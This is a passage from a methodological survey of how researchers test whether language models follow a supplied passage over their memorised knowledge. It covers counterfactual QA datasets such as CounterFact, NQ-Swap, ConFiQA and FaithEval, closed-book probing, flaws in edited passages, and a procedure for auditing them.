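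The facts also need checking. CounterFact includes the false statement that the twin city of Tirana is Shanghai, but a city can have several twins, so this may not conflict with anything a model has learned. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues give "Sacramento is the capital of Harding County" as an example of contradictory text, though it doesn't deny that Sacramento is the capital of California. In another CounterFact record, the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". Meng and colleagues had to look up the source data to establish that this meant pastoral music, because the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited models wrote about landscapes instead.

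Some models also get the true facts wrong. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records that Meng and colleagues tested, and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) did so in 16.3%. A passage stating the false object in one of these records wouldn't contradict the answer the model already favoured. Recent models get far more of these facts right, but a researcher still has to test each model without the passage first.

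### Counterfacts, NQ-Swap and NQ-SUB

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset they call Counterfacts, which is unrelated to CounterFact. Counterfacts consists of Natural Questions items in which the answer's name has been replaced with another in the passage, following Longpre and colleagues. The question about America's enemy in the First World War, with Taiwan in place of Germany, is one example.

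Many other papers call this sort of data NQ-Swap. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, a 2024 paper on another decoding method, calls it NQ-SUB. Its researchers made their own set by following the published procedure. They selected questions with named entities as answers and replaced each answer in the passage with a random entity. NQ-SUB may therefore contain different questions and substitutes from Counterfacts, so scores on the two are only roughly comparable.

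Counterfacts and CounterFact are very different datasets. A Counterfacts item has a real search query and a Wikipedia passage with a changed name. A CounterFact item has an unfinished sentence and two possible endings, one true and one false, but no passage. When a paper's spelling is unclear, its citation usually shows which dataset it used. Longpre and colleagues introduced Counterfacts, and Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact.

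### Four datasets in one benchmark

Yuan and colleagues tested COIECD on three ordinary datasets, SQuAD, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, and on Counterfacts, which contains only false passages. COIECD strengthens the influence of the passage only where the model's probabilities suggest a conflict. Earlier studies of such methods had mostly used passages that all contained conflicts, but in practice nobody knows in advance whether a passage will contradict a model's memory. The three ordinary datasets include some passages that conflict with the model's memory and some that don't.

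| Dataset | Part used | Approximate size | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Development set | 4,000 | The long answer | Exact match and F1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Development set | 6,000 | The original paragraph | Exact match and F1 |
| StrategyQA | Training set | 2,000 | All the evidence paragraphs, joined together | Accuracy |
| Counterfacts | Natural Questions items with swapped answers | 6,000 | The edited passage | Exact match and F1 |

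F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the reference answer. The researchers ran two sizes each of LLaMA2, OPT and FLAN-T5, with no worked examples in the prompt. They compared COIECD with regular decoding and three other methods. One of these, context-aware decoding (CAD), strengthens the passage's influence on every word.

The main experiments use gold passages, which annotators chose because they contain the answer or the evidence for it. This keeps search errors out of the results, but it also makes the task easier than real use because somebody has already found the right text. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with passages from a search system, on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. With regular decoding, the model gave an exactly matching answer 16.80% of the time when it received the top search result, and 34.92% of the time when the researchers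 filtered out the passages that didn't help.

The development set of Natural Questions has 7,830 items, and the subset of about 4,000 probably includes only those with both a long and a short answer. SQuAD's development set has more than 10,000 questions, about a tenth of the whole dataset, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain why they used only about 6,000. Anyone repeating the experiment would need their exact list.

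For StrategyQA, the researchers chose the training set because it is larger than the test set, with 2,290 questions against 490. They did not train on it themselves. But developers often include public training sets in their models' training data, and a model already trained on these questions and answers could score well without using the paragraphs.

Counterfacts has about 6,000 items and Natural Questions about 4,000, so their items can't match one to one. If a model scores lower on Counterfacts than on Natural Questions, some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Paired datasets such as ConFiQA avoid this problem.

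Yuan and colleagues also count every Counterfacts item as a conflict, reasoning that a model wouldn't have learned a randomly chosen substitute. That is reasonable for a model that has learned the true answer, but OPT-6.7B has learned hardly any of the true answers, so most of these items are presumably unknown items for it.

The table compares what the datasets can contribute to a test of context-faithfulness. It treats Counterfacts, NQ-Swap and NQ-SUB as one kind of data.

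| Dataset | What the model sees | What a score can reveal | What a score can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | An ordinary paragraph and a question about it | Whether the model can find and copy the answer | Whether it would follow the passage against its memory |
| Natural Questions, with the long answer as passage | An ordinary paragraph or table and a real search query | Whether the model can find an answer to a question whose author hadn't seen the passage | Whether a right answer came from the passage or from memory, and whether the model could have found the paragraph on a full page |
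| StrategyQA | Several ordinary paragraphs and a yes/no question | Whether the model can draw a conclusion from several facts | Whether an error came from ignoring the text or from bad reasoning, and whether a right answer was a guess |
| Counterfacts, NQ-Swap and NQ-SUB | A paragraph with a swapped name and a real search query | Whether the model gives the passage answer when it is false | Whether the model had a memory answer to override, and how it handles answers that aren't names |
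| CounterFact | An unfinished sentence, plus whatever passage the researcher writes | Whether the model accepts a false statement about a simple fact | How the model would treat other passages about the same fact |

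## Testing what the model already knows

Before counting conflicts, researchers run a closed-book probe, in which they ask the model each question without its passage. The number of conflicts a study appears to contain can depend on the rule they use to sort the answers.

### Running the probe

The probe's prompt should stay as close as possible to the main one, apart from the missing passage. In their main test, Lee and colleagues tell the model to answer using the passage and to reply in a few words at most. For closed-book answers, they remove the passage and the reference to it but keep the length limit. Without that limit, a model might reply with a paragraph, which would score badly against a one-word reference answer even if it was correct.

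One reply doesn't show whether the model has a settled answer, since it might reply differently next time. Lee and colleagues sample three replies to each question. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* samples five at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' three phrasings also expose answers that depend on the wording of the question.

The researcher then needs a threshold for counting a question as known. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* requires the model to be right in at least four of the five replies (80%). A model that picked at random between two options would pass this test 19% of the time, compared with 50% if it were asked only once. Lee and colleagues use questions with free-form answers, so they score each reply with F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, and count a question as known if the average is at least 0.5.

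That cut-off allows for small differences in wording, but it also lets some wrong answers pass and makes some correct ones fail. If the reference answer is "Michelle Obama", the reply "Barack Obama" scores exactly 0.5 and passes. If the reference answer is "Germany", the reply "The United States fought Germany in World War I" scores about 0.22 and fails.

Some questions aren't suitable for testing what a model already knows. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, distinguish questions about general knowledge, such as who the current president is, from questions about the passage itself, such as what its narrator meant. Only general-knowledge questions make sense without the passage. They class SQuAD as a general-knowledge dataset, but a wrong closed-book answer to some of its questions, such as one about a Shakespeare scholar,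 is not evidence of what the model remembers.

### Counting ignorance as conflict

Yuan and colleagues count an item as conflicting if the model's closed-book answer has an F1 below 0.5 against the reference answer, and call the rest non-conflicting. They reason that if the model answers wrongly, it lacks the knowledge in the passage, so its own knowledge must disagree with the passage.

But the rule doesn't distinguish a model that always names Japan as America's enemy in the First World War from one that names a different country each time it is asked. Only the first model has a consistent answer that the passage could contradict.

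The table shows the percentage of items that count as conflicting for each model.

| Model | Natural Questions | SQuAD | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 81.91 | 84.18 | 40.31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 76.79 | 82.06 | 39.43 |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.34 | 97.48 | 94.98 |
| OPT-13B | 97.21 | 95.41 | 88.91 |
| FLAN-T5-3B | 88.07 | 92.30 | 36.11 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.80 | 90.55 | 33.23 |

Since OPT-6.7B recalls so few facts, the 99.34% of Natural Questions items classed as conflicting must be mostly questions it can't answer from memory. Only about 26 of the roughly 4,000 questions are non-conflicting, too few to show how the model behaves when the passage agrees with its own answer.

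The sorting also affects how to interpret the main results. With the passage in the prompt and regular decoding, LLaMA2-13B exactly matched a reference answer on 73.05% of the non-conflicting Natural Questions items but only 38.45% of the conflicting ones. Yuan and colleagues link this gap to earlier findings that larger models tend to ignore passages that contradict their memory.

That may explain part of it, but there are other possible reasons. On non-conflicting items, the model can answer correctly without using the passage. The questions it can't answer alone may also be harder to answer from a passage, for example because their answers are longer. To show that memory overrode the passage, one would have to check how many wrong answers matched the model's closed-book answers.

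### Lucky guesses on yes/no questions

LLaMA2-13B answered 60.57% of the StrategyQA questions correctly without the paragraphs, so Yuan and colleagues count that share as non-conflicting. But some of those answers will be lucky guesses. The guessing formula for StrategyQA, with *k* now the share that the model knows without the paragraphs, becomes

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.6057

which gives *k* = 0.21. If its guesses were right half the time, the model knew the answers to only about 21% of the questions, and about two-thirds of the non-conflicting group were lucky guesses. The true share could be higher, because Geva and colleagues' filtering may have left questions that mislead models into being wrong more than half the time.

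A guess in this sense can stay the same from one attempt to the next. When LLaMA2-13B received the paragraphs, it correctly answered 96.54% of the non-conflicting questions and 57.36% of the conflicting ones. If only chance had separated the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, the paragraphs should have helped equally with both. The model would then have been right on about 57% of the questions it had guessed luckily, and its accuracy on the non-conflicting group could have reached only about 72%, even if it got every answer it knew right.

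The much higher score suggests that the model leaned consistently towards "yes" or "no" on many questions and often kept its answer after reading the paragraphs. A passage can conflict with such a leaning even though the leaning may be no more accurate than chance. Repeating the question won't show whether the model knows the answer or only leans towards it. A better check is to ask the model for the underlying facts, using the steps that StrategyQA lists for each question.

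OPT-6.7B got only 5.02% of the StrategyQA questions right without the paragraphs, about 115 of 2,290, probably because most of its replies were not recognisable as "yes" or "no" and therefore counted as wrong. Lack of knowledge would not explain this score, since guessing would get about 50% right. To get 5% with readable answers, a model would have to know most of the answers and give the opposite.

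This is an inference from the score, but another result supports it. When given the paragraphs, OPT-6.7B correctly answered only 40.87% of the 115 questions it had supposedly known. The 94.98% of StrategyQA items that count as conflicting for this model therefore probably reflect a formatting problem and are weak evidence of either conflict or ignorance.

### Stricter filters

Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly from the original passage, so if the model fails after the passage is edited, the edit is the likely cause. This filter doesn't show that the model could answer from memory, because it could have read the answer, such as "Germany", in the passage.

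Longpre and colleagues had trained the model on some of the questions, which is separate evidence that it remembered their answers. They also tested questions whose answers had never appeared in the training set. On these, the model gave the original answer less often relative to the substitute, which is consistent with it having memorized fewer of these facts.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. When they gave GPT-3.5 a plain prompt and a passage with the answer replaced by another name, its reply contained the original answer in 32.1% of cases and the substitute in 59.0%. The model had given the original answers without a passage, so the 32.1% can reasonably be attributed to memory.

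However, this filter can discard conflicts in which the model's memory is wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 is given a passage saying that Elon Musk is the CEO of Twitter but still answers "Jack Dorsey", because its training data is older. If the answer key says "Elon Musk", the model fails the closed-book probe and the filter removes the question, even though the passage contradicts what the model learned.

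The problem doesn't arise with swapped names, because the original answer in the key is the one the model is expected to give from memory. On a test of current facts, though, the filter would remove questions that the model answers with outdated information, and correcting such answers is a main reason for giving models passages.

Some datasets already include the answers a model gave from memory. ConflictQA records what GPT-4 answered when the dataset was built, and other models may answer differently. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* therefore re-tests all five of its models on every question and keeps a question only if each model passes the 80% threshold. Of 142 suitable questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of advanced multiple-choice questions, 86 passed.

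Keeping only the questions that every model passes means that all the models are tested on the same questions, and that a question is very unlikely to be kept because of lucky guesses. Five models guessing independently on a question with two options would all pass about once in 4,300 attempts. But the remaining questions are easy for every model, and adding a weaker model to the study would leave even fewer.

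This filter doesn't count unreadable replies against a model, which avoids the problem with OPT-6.7B. But a model could pass with one correct reply and four unreadable ones, so it would be sensible to also require a minimum number of readable replies.

### Gains on known and unknown questions

Swapping a name in a passage does not always create a conflict, because the model may not know the original answer. In Lee and colleagues' closed-book probe on NQ-Swap, six open models had an average F1 of 24.4 out of 100 against the original answers, so they usually could not state the fact that the edited passage was meant to contradict. They may have held some other answer, but they probably did not know the answers to many of the questions.

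Shaier and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a model without the true answer in memory may already have the altered one there, and the edited passage would then agree with its memory. This almost never happens on NQ-Swap, where closed-book replies had an average F1 of 0.3 against the substitutes. It could be more common in datasets whose false answers are popular misconceptions.

Lee and colleagues then split the results of factorized contrastive decoding, their method for amplifying the influence of the passage and the instruction, by whether the model had answered each question correctly in the probe. The method raised F1 by 10.3 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 6.7 points on the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 5.9 points, so the method seems to help more when the model has a correct memory to override.

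Yet the gain on the other questions is almost two-thirds as large. Some of that gain may come from overriding wrong memories or facts the model half knew. The method might also help models find the answer in the passage or state it more briefly. A reader who saw only the overall gain of 8.0 points on NQ-Swap could easily take all of it as evidence that the method overcomes memory.

The probe also helps to interpret answers given after irrelevant passages. Shaier and colleagues want a model to give the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with none, whether or not that answer is true. In a test of context-faithfulness, "unknown" would be the better answer. In either case, if the model repeats its closed-book answer after reading an irrelevant passage, the answer probably came from memory.

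### Susceptibility scores

Knowledge comes in degrees, which a label such as "known" hides. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose a continuous measure, the susceptibility score. It measures how far passages in general can move a model's answer to a question about a particular person, place or thing:

χ = *H*(*A* | *q*) − *H*(*A* | *C*, *q*)

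Here *A* is the answer, *C* the passage, *q* the question and *H* entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the model's answer when we don't know which passage it has read. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the passage.

Suppose two equally likely passages each name a different city as the capital of Slovenia. A model that always answers "Ljubljana" has no uncertainty in its answer, so both terms are 0 and its score is 0. A model that always follows the passage gives each city half the time, so the first term is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second term is 0, so the score is about 0.69.

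Du and colleagues computed these scores for the Pythia models on 122 types of fact, such as capitals and official languages. For each type, they used 50 real names and 50 invented ones, assuming that a model has no memory of invented names. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 types with open-ended questions, and in 61 with yes/no questions.

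The smallest model (70 million parameters) showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real names. Scores also tended to be lower for names that often appeared near the correct answer in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Du and colleagues compute the score using only the first token of each answer, so they can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. Only six of the 600 passages for each type of fact mention any given name, so the score mainly reflects passages about something else. Computing it also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

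A more basic problem with using susceptibility to sort test items is that it measures how much passages change the model's answers, which is close to what a test of context-faithfulness measures. If researchers labelled the most susceptible items as unknown, they would move many of the items on which the model follows the passage into that group, and the model would look less faithful on the remaining conflicting items. The share of closed-book replies that agree with each other is a simpler graded measure and doesn't depend on any passage.

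### A three-way sort

A sort into conflicting, agreeing and unknown items should depend on what the model answers without the passage and how consistently it does so. Whether that answer is true doesn't matter. One workable procedure is:

1. Ask each question ten times without the passage, using several phrasings and the same format instructions as in the main test.
2. Group replies that mean the same, such as "USA" and "United States". Set unreadable replies aside, and revise the prompt if there are many of them.
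3. If one answer makes up at least 80% of the readable replies, record it as the memory answer. The item is agreeing if the passage supports the same answer and conflicting if it supports a different one.
4. If no answer reaches 80%, or if the model mostly replies that it doesn't know, the item is unknown.

The table applies this procedure to invented replies to the question about America's enemy in the First World War.

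| Ten closed-book replies | Passage answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Germany 9, Japan 1 | Taiwan | Conflicting |
| Germany 9, Japan 1 | Germany | Agreeing |
| Japan 8, Germany 2 | Germany | Conflicting |
| Germany 4, Japan 3, Spain 3 | Taiwan | Unknown |

In the third row, the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. Zhou and colleagues' filter would drop this item. Yuan and colleagues' rule would keep it but group it with the last row.

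Ten replies and a threshold of 80% are arbitrary choices, so the analysis is worth repeating at another threshold, such as 60%, to see whether the conclusions change. Yes/no questions also need the check on underlying facts. Each model will have its own set of conflicting items, so a comparison between models should include a separate score for the items that conflict for all of them.

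## Building and checking counterfactual passages

To create a conflict, a researcher needs a passage that clearly supports a different answer from the one the model gives from memory. Most studies get one by editing an existing passage or by having a language model write a false one. Both methods produce some faulty passages that wouldn't lead even a careful reader to the intended answer. A model's failure on one of these isn't evidence that it relied on memory.

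### Four kinds of substitute

Longpre and colleagues wrote software to edit the passages automatically. It uses spaCy, a program that recognises names and numbers in text, to keep only questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. It then picks a substitute, replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage with it, and records it as the new correct answer.

They tried four kinds of substitute. The table shows how each one changes a passage for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" The last two columns come from their own grading of 80 to 100 Natural Questions items per row.

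| Kind | Where the substitute comes from | Who guards the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | The United Nations | 16% | Not measured |
| Popularity | Anything of the same type in Wikidata, a public database of facts, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
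| Alias | Another name for the same answer in Wikidata | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

Corpus substitution is the basic kind, and most of Longpre and colleagues' results rest on it. The other three help to explain those results.

For popularity substitution, the researchers made five edited passages for each question about a person, replacing the original answer with names that ranged from obscure to famous. T5, the model they had trained, answered with the substitute name more often when it was famous, at least when the original answer had appeared in its training data. Two teams that swap names in the same passages can therefore get different scores just because they picked different names.

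Type swaps replace an answer with one of a different type, which makes the passage deliberately absurd. When a name replaced a date or number that had appeared as an answer in T5's training data, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. T5 failed to follow the context in these cases, but a sensible reader would also doubt a type-swapped passage, such as one in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven.

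Alias substitution replaces the answer with another name for the same person, such as Saint Peter for Simon Peter, so it creates no conflict and either name counts as right. It shows how much the editing itself disturbs a model. T5 gave neither name at least 15% of the time, although it had answered all these questions correctly from the original passages. In a sample of 40 such replies, 40% were the original answer in other words, so the failure rate overstates the disturbance. Still, the editing, rather than the model's memory, probably causes some of the stray answers after a corpus swap.

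### Why a perfect reader can't score 100

To measure correctness, a grader read the question with the edited passage and highlighted the answer. The item passed if the grader highlighted the substitute. Of the corpus swaps, 82% passed, so a model that read exactly as the graders did would score about 82%, not 100%.

The ceiling is higher when researchers first drop the questions that a model can't answer from the original passage, as Longpre and colleagues did. If every item that fails in its original form also fails after editing, the ceiling on the remaining items is 82/91, or about 90%.

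With 80 to 100 items, the 82% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and the nine-point gap between edited and original passages could be due to chance. The 14-point gap in fluency is less likely to be. The graders had also designed the edits, and independent graders might have been stricter.

Faulty items explain only a minority of T5's failures, since T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. They matter more for a model that scores above 80%, which may have little room left to improve. At that level, a small difference between two methods could come from the faulty items.

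### What goes wrong in an edited passage

Some substitutes make no sense. One passage about American agriculture gave the number of farmers as 3.2 million. The edit changed this to "1000 sq metres farmers" because the software treats areas and head counts as the same type. The model answered "757,900", which the same sentence gives as the number of agricultural workers.

The software can also replace too much. For the question "what is east of the jordan river?", it replaced the answer, the country of Jordan, with "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan. It also changed the river's name, so the passage now describes the "His Airness River" and no longer mentions the Jordan River.

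More often, string replacement changes too little. A search for "Germany" will miss "German", "Berlin" and "the Reich". It will also miss pronouns, so a passage may still say "she" after a man's name replaces a woman's. Longer inputs are more likely to keep some reference to the old answer.

Even after every mention of the original answer is replaced, other details can contradict the substitute. A passage edited to be about a war on Taiwan could still describe trenches in France. Sometimes the passage also supports a second answer that the edit didn't touch. In a passage about a woman named Abby, the software changed her first university from Louisiana State to Canberra but left in her master's degree from Georgia State. When asked where she went to college, the model answered "georgia state university", which is right but doesn't match the substitute.

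If traces of the original answer remain in a passage, the model may read that answer there instead of recalling it. This can inflate the memorisation ratio, which measures how often a model keeps the original answer. Garbled sentences and second answers mostly produce replies that match neither the original answer nor the substitute.

Comparing two methods on the same items only partly removes the problem. Both methods face the same faults, but a decoding method that amplifies the influence of the passage will also amplify any traces of the old answer in it.

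### ConFiQA: writing a true passage, then changing it

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ConFiQA, which starts from Wikidata facts instead of passages. They took 30,295 facts about 5,042 popular subjects, covering 41 relations such as "capital" and "employer". They chose popular subjects because models would probably have learned those facts, so an item is more likely to conflict with what a model has learned than one built from a random search query.

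For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a description of the subject, about 100 words long, that mentioned the true answer. Software then replaced that answer with another of the same type. It also replaced the answer's other names and word forms, so "Indian" became "American" when the United States replaced India. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4 to write the false version because it might have ignored or contradicted a claim that conflicted with its training.

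The dataset has three parts of 6,000 items each:

- In QA, the question depends on one fact, which is false in the passage.
- In MR (multi-hop reasoning), the question depends on a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false. The chain then continues with true facts about the substitute.
- In MC (multi-conflicts), every fact in the chain is false.

One MC item asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the passage, Moore is American and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić is president of the United States. A model that follows the passage would answer Komšić, while one relying on memory alone would answer Charles III. A model that accepted Moore's new citizenship but not the new president might have answered Joe Biden, who was president when the dataset came out. Chains can therefore show when a model follows only part of a passage,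 which a single swapped name can't do.

But ConFiQA still has faults, including one in an example that Bi and colleagues print. The question is about the currency of the country where the film *Gully Boy* originated, and the edit changes that country from India to the United States. The edited passage describes an "American Hindi-language" film and then has the garbled phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai".

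The software has replaced the word "in". Bi and colleagues don't comment on this, but IN is India's country code, so a case-insensitive search for India's other names would produce this error. If that is the cause, other passages about India will have it too, and passages about Italy (IT) or Norway (NO) may have similar errors.

The passage also keeps the references to Mumbai and Hindi, so a model that answers "Indian rupee" could be recalling the film or inferring from the setting and language that the film is Indian.

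### FaithEval: writing the false passage from scratch

For the counterfactual part of *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) avoided leftovers by generating new passages instead of editing existing ones. They took multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, a school-level set that comes without passages, and picked one wrong option for each at random. GPT-4o then wrote several paragraphs with invented evidence for that option. Its instructions were to blend the evidence in, add paragraphs that don't bear on the answer, and never mention the other options. The roughly 1,000 resulting items have fluent passages, and their answers needn't be names.

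A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that the passage supports the chosen option and no other. Software also checked that every word of the option appears in the passage. People reviewed every item in another part of FaithEval, but not in this one. Ming and colleagues relied on the software because it had agreed almost perfectly with human judgments in a pilot study.

Only 68.9% of the passages contain the option as an exact phrase. The others may still support it in different words, but that support is harder to verify. On the passages that do contain the exact phrase, most models still did much worse than they had with no passage. People answered 95% of a separate subset correctly, while GPT-4o answered 47.5% of the full set correctly, so unclear passages are unlikely to explain most of its errors.

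Fluent text can still have weak logic, however. In one example, the question is which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water, and the intended answer is that wood is magnetic. According to the passage, branches in water were drawn towards magnets, and Scandinavian shipbuilders used magnetised wood because they believed it helped with navigation and stability. The passage ends by suggesting that magnetism adds "intrigue" to the question of why a branch floats, but the published extract never plainly states that magnetism keeps the branch up. A careful reader could pick the intended option by elimination, but could also object that the passage doesn't explain floating.

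A passage written from scratch also has no true version. Researchers can compare a model's score with and without the passage, but they can't isolate the effect of changing one fact, as they can with ConFiQA's pairs.

A compromise between the two approaches is to have a language model do the editing. For the part of FaithEval about contradictory documents, GPT-4o edited real passages sentence by sentence, putting in a new answer and rephrasing or removing whatever no longer made sense. Three people then judged each item, and the majority decided whether to keep it. When given the edited and original passages separately, most models scored at least as high on the edited ones. Command R, for example, scored 88% on the edited passages and 81% on the originals. Many of these questions can't be answered without a passage, so the scores mostly show that the edited text is readable and are weaker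 evidence of how models handle conflicts with memory.

### Faithfulness-QA: name swaps on a large scale

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) returned to swapping names in *Faithfulness-QA*, mainly to produce training data. They made 99,094 edited items from 174,640 questions in SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. They took the substitutes from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers in eight types, which they extracted from SQuAD's passages.

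Several of their rules address problems with earlier swaps. A substitute must have the same type as the original and be between 0.3 and 3 times as long. It must not already appear in the passage, because it could have another role there. They also reject passages that mention the original answer more than ten times. Most rejected questions failed at an earlier stage, though. In 64% of cases, the software couldn't match the answer to a name, date or number. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about how models treat answers such as "gravity".

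Ju and colleagues report that 200 randomly chosen items passed all four of their quality checks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two checks, that the passage has changed and that it contains the substitute answer, repeat filters that every item had already passed. A third confirms that the original answer is gone, which is nearly certain after software has replaced every mention. The fourth compares the lengths of the original and altered passages. None of the checks required anyone to read the passages, and all 200 items came from the SQuAD half of the dataset.

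The paper's examples show that the checks can miss clues to the original name. A passage about the actor David Soul replaces Chicago with Amritsar, a city in India. It now says that Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox", where "Illinois" and "White Sox" still point to Chicago.

In another example, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the intended answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage printed as the edited version still names the Maldives. Either the swap failed or the paper shows the wrong text. An AI agent carried out the project and drafted the paper, and its human proofreaders evidently missed the mismatch.

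Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations and that some passages are implausible. They didn't test any models on the data. Anyone using it for evaluation would first need to find out how often people give the intended answer.

### When edited items contradict each other

Each item in these datasets normally comes with its own passage, so *Gully Boy* can be American in one item and Indian in another without causing problems. But if a researcher puts all the facts into one database and has the model search it, the model could find both countries, and no answer would be clearly right.

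In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted one database for 1,000 items from ConFiQA's MR part, with a single value for each pair of subject and relation, such as *Gully Boy* and "country of origin". They calculated that, with this constraint, at most 356 items could use their false version. The other 644 had to keep their true version.

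The other 644 items are still usable with their own passages. The limit depends partly on keeping all 1,000 items, because the true versions also rule out some false versions. Dropping some items altogether might therefore allow more false versions.

The calculation also covers only the facts in each item's chain. Noonan and colleagues used ConFiQA's full passages for a comparison method that searches text, and those passages contain many other statements. The calculation wouldn't detect any contradictions among these other statements.

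### Auditing a sample

A small test set can be checked carefully. In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) built a test from 40 SQuAD questions and rewrote every contradictory passage to meet six conditions. Each passage had to be grammatical, give an answer of the same type as the original, contradict the original, leave out the original answer, change the sentence containing the answer where possible, and give no hint of the conflict. Two outside annotators judged the items without seeing the intended labels, and both recognised the conflict in all 40 cases.

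Because the annotators saw the true and false passages together, this result shows only that the passages disagree, not that a person would give the intended answer from the false passage alone. The annotators also agreed much less often (74.4%) on whether an answer was valid. This was mainly because the form didn't make clear what to enter when the documents conflict, so a form for auditors needs a trial run too.

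Chains of facts require additional checks. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a manual review of whether the chain is coherent, whether each replacement is of the right kind and matches across sources, and whether the final answer follows.

Nobody can read 99,094 passages this closely, but a sample is enough to estimate how many are faulty. The following order keeps the reviewers from learning the intended answer too early:

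1. Draw at least 100 items at random. If 80% of them pass, the margin of error is about eight points either way.
2. Give two people the question and the edited passage, and nothing else. Ask them to answer from the passage alone, or to reply that it contains no answer. The item passes this step if both give the passage answer.
3. Ask them whether the passage supports any other answer, as with Abby's second university.
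4. Show them the original passage and answer. Have them look for traces of the old answer, including other names, abbreviations, adjectives and pronouns.
5. Have them mark details that fit only the old answer, such as Mumbai in the passage about an American film. Few swapped passages will be free of these, so decide beforehand how many to accept.
6. Compare the two versions word by word for unintended changes, such as a renamed river or a missing "in".
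7. Check that the substitute is really a different answer and is false. It might be another name for the original, or a second true answer.
8. If the question depends on a chain of facts, check each link as well as the final answer.
9. If the items will share a database, search all of them, and not just the sample, for facts that contradict each other.
10. Repeat step 2 with the original passages and two new people. Publish both pass rates next to the models' scores, and check whether the main comparison comes out the same on the items that passed every step.

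## Long passages and multiple documents

In tests by Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B was told to answer strictly from the passage. It gave the passage answer on every CounterFact item but on only 63.0% of NQ-Swap items. Without a passage, its accuracy was about the same on both datasets, at 91.5% for NQ-Swap. For the other four models, the rate of passage answers differed by 35 to 50 points between the two datasets.

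One possible reason is that NQ-Swap passages come from Wikipedia pages and contain much besides the answer. Several things can go wrong with a long input even if the model has no preference for its memory:

- The model may fail to find the answer.
- The software may cut off part of the input. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, limited inputs from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several paragraphs, to 12,000 characters. This removed at least one necessary paragraph from 171 of 2,000 questions (8.6%).
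- Other text may offer a rival answer, such as a second date or a second university.
- An edit may miss a mention of the old answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, retrieved 100 passages for each Natural Questions query and found the answer in 16.7 of them on average, so there are many mentions to catch.

If the model then gives its memory answer, the score looks the same as if it had read the passage and rejected it.

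### Which datasets are affected

The long answers in Natural Questions often contain other names and numbers of the same type as the answer. Counterfacts and NQ-Swap have the same problem because they are built from Natural Questions.

When StrategyQA's evidence paragraphs are joined, the text for one reasoning step is a distraction during the others. A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show whether the model overlooked a paragraph.

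HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Its standard version mixes those two with up to eight distractors. MuSiQue provides twenty paragraphs per question, of which two to four are needed for the answer.

SQuAD is the least affected, since each question comes with a single paragraph. But Jin and colleagues added paragraphs from other SQuAD items as distractors, so even a SQuAD score may not measure how well a model reads one short passage.

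### Passages from a search system

Yuan and colleagues also compared decoding methods using passages picked by a search system. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on conflicting Natural Questions items, with and without an oracle reranker, an idealised filter that removes every unhelpful passage.

| Passage | Regular decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 16.80 | 16.23 | 16.84 |
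| With the oracle reranker | 34.92 | 34.10 | 35.82 |

Better passages doubled the score with no change to the model. A researcher who saw only the 16.80% score might conclude that the model had ignored its context, when the context often didn't help.

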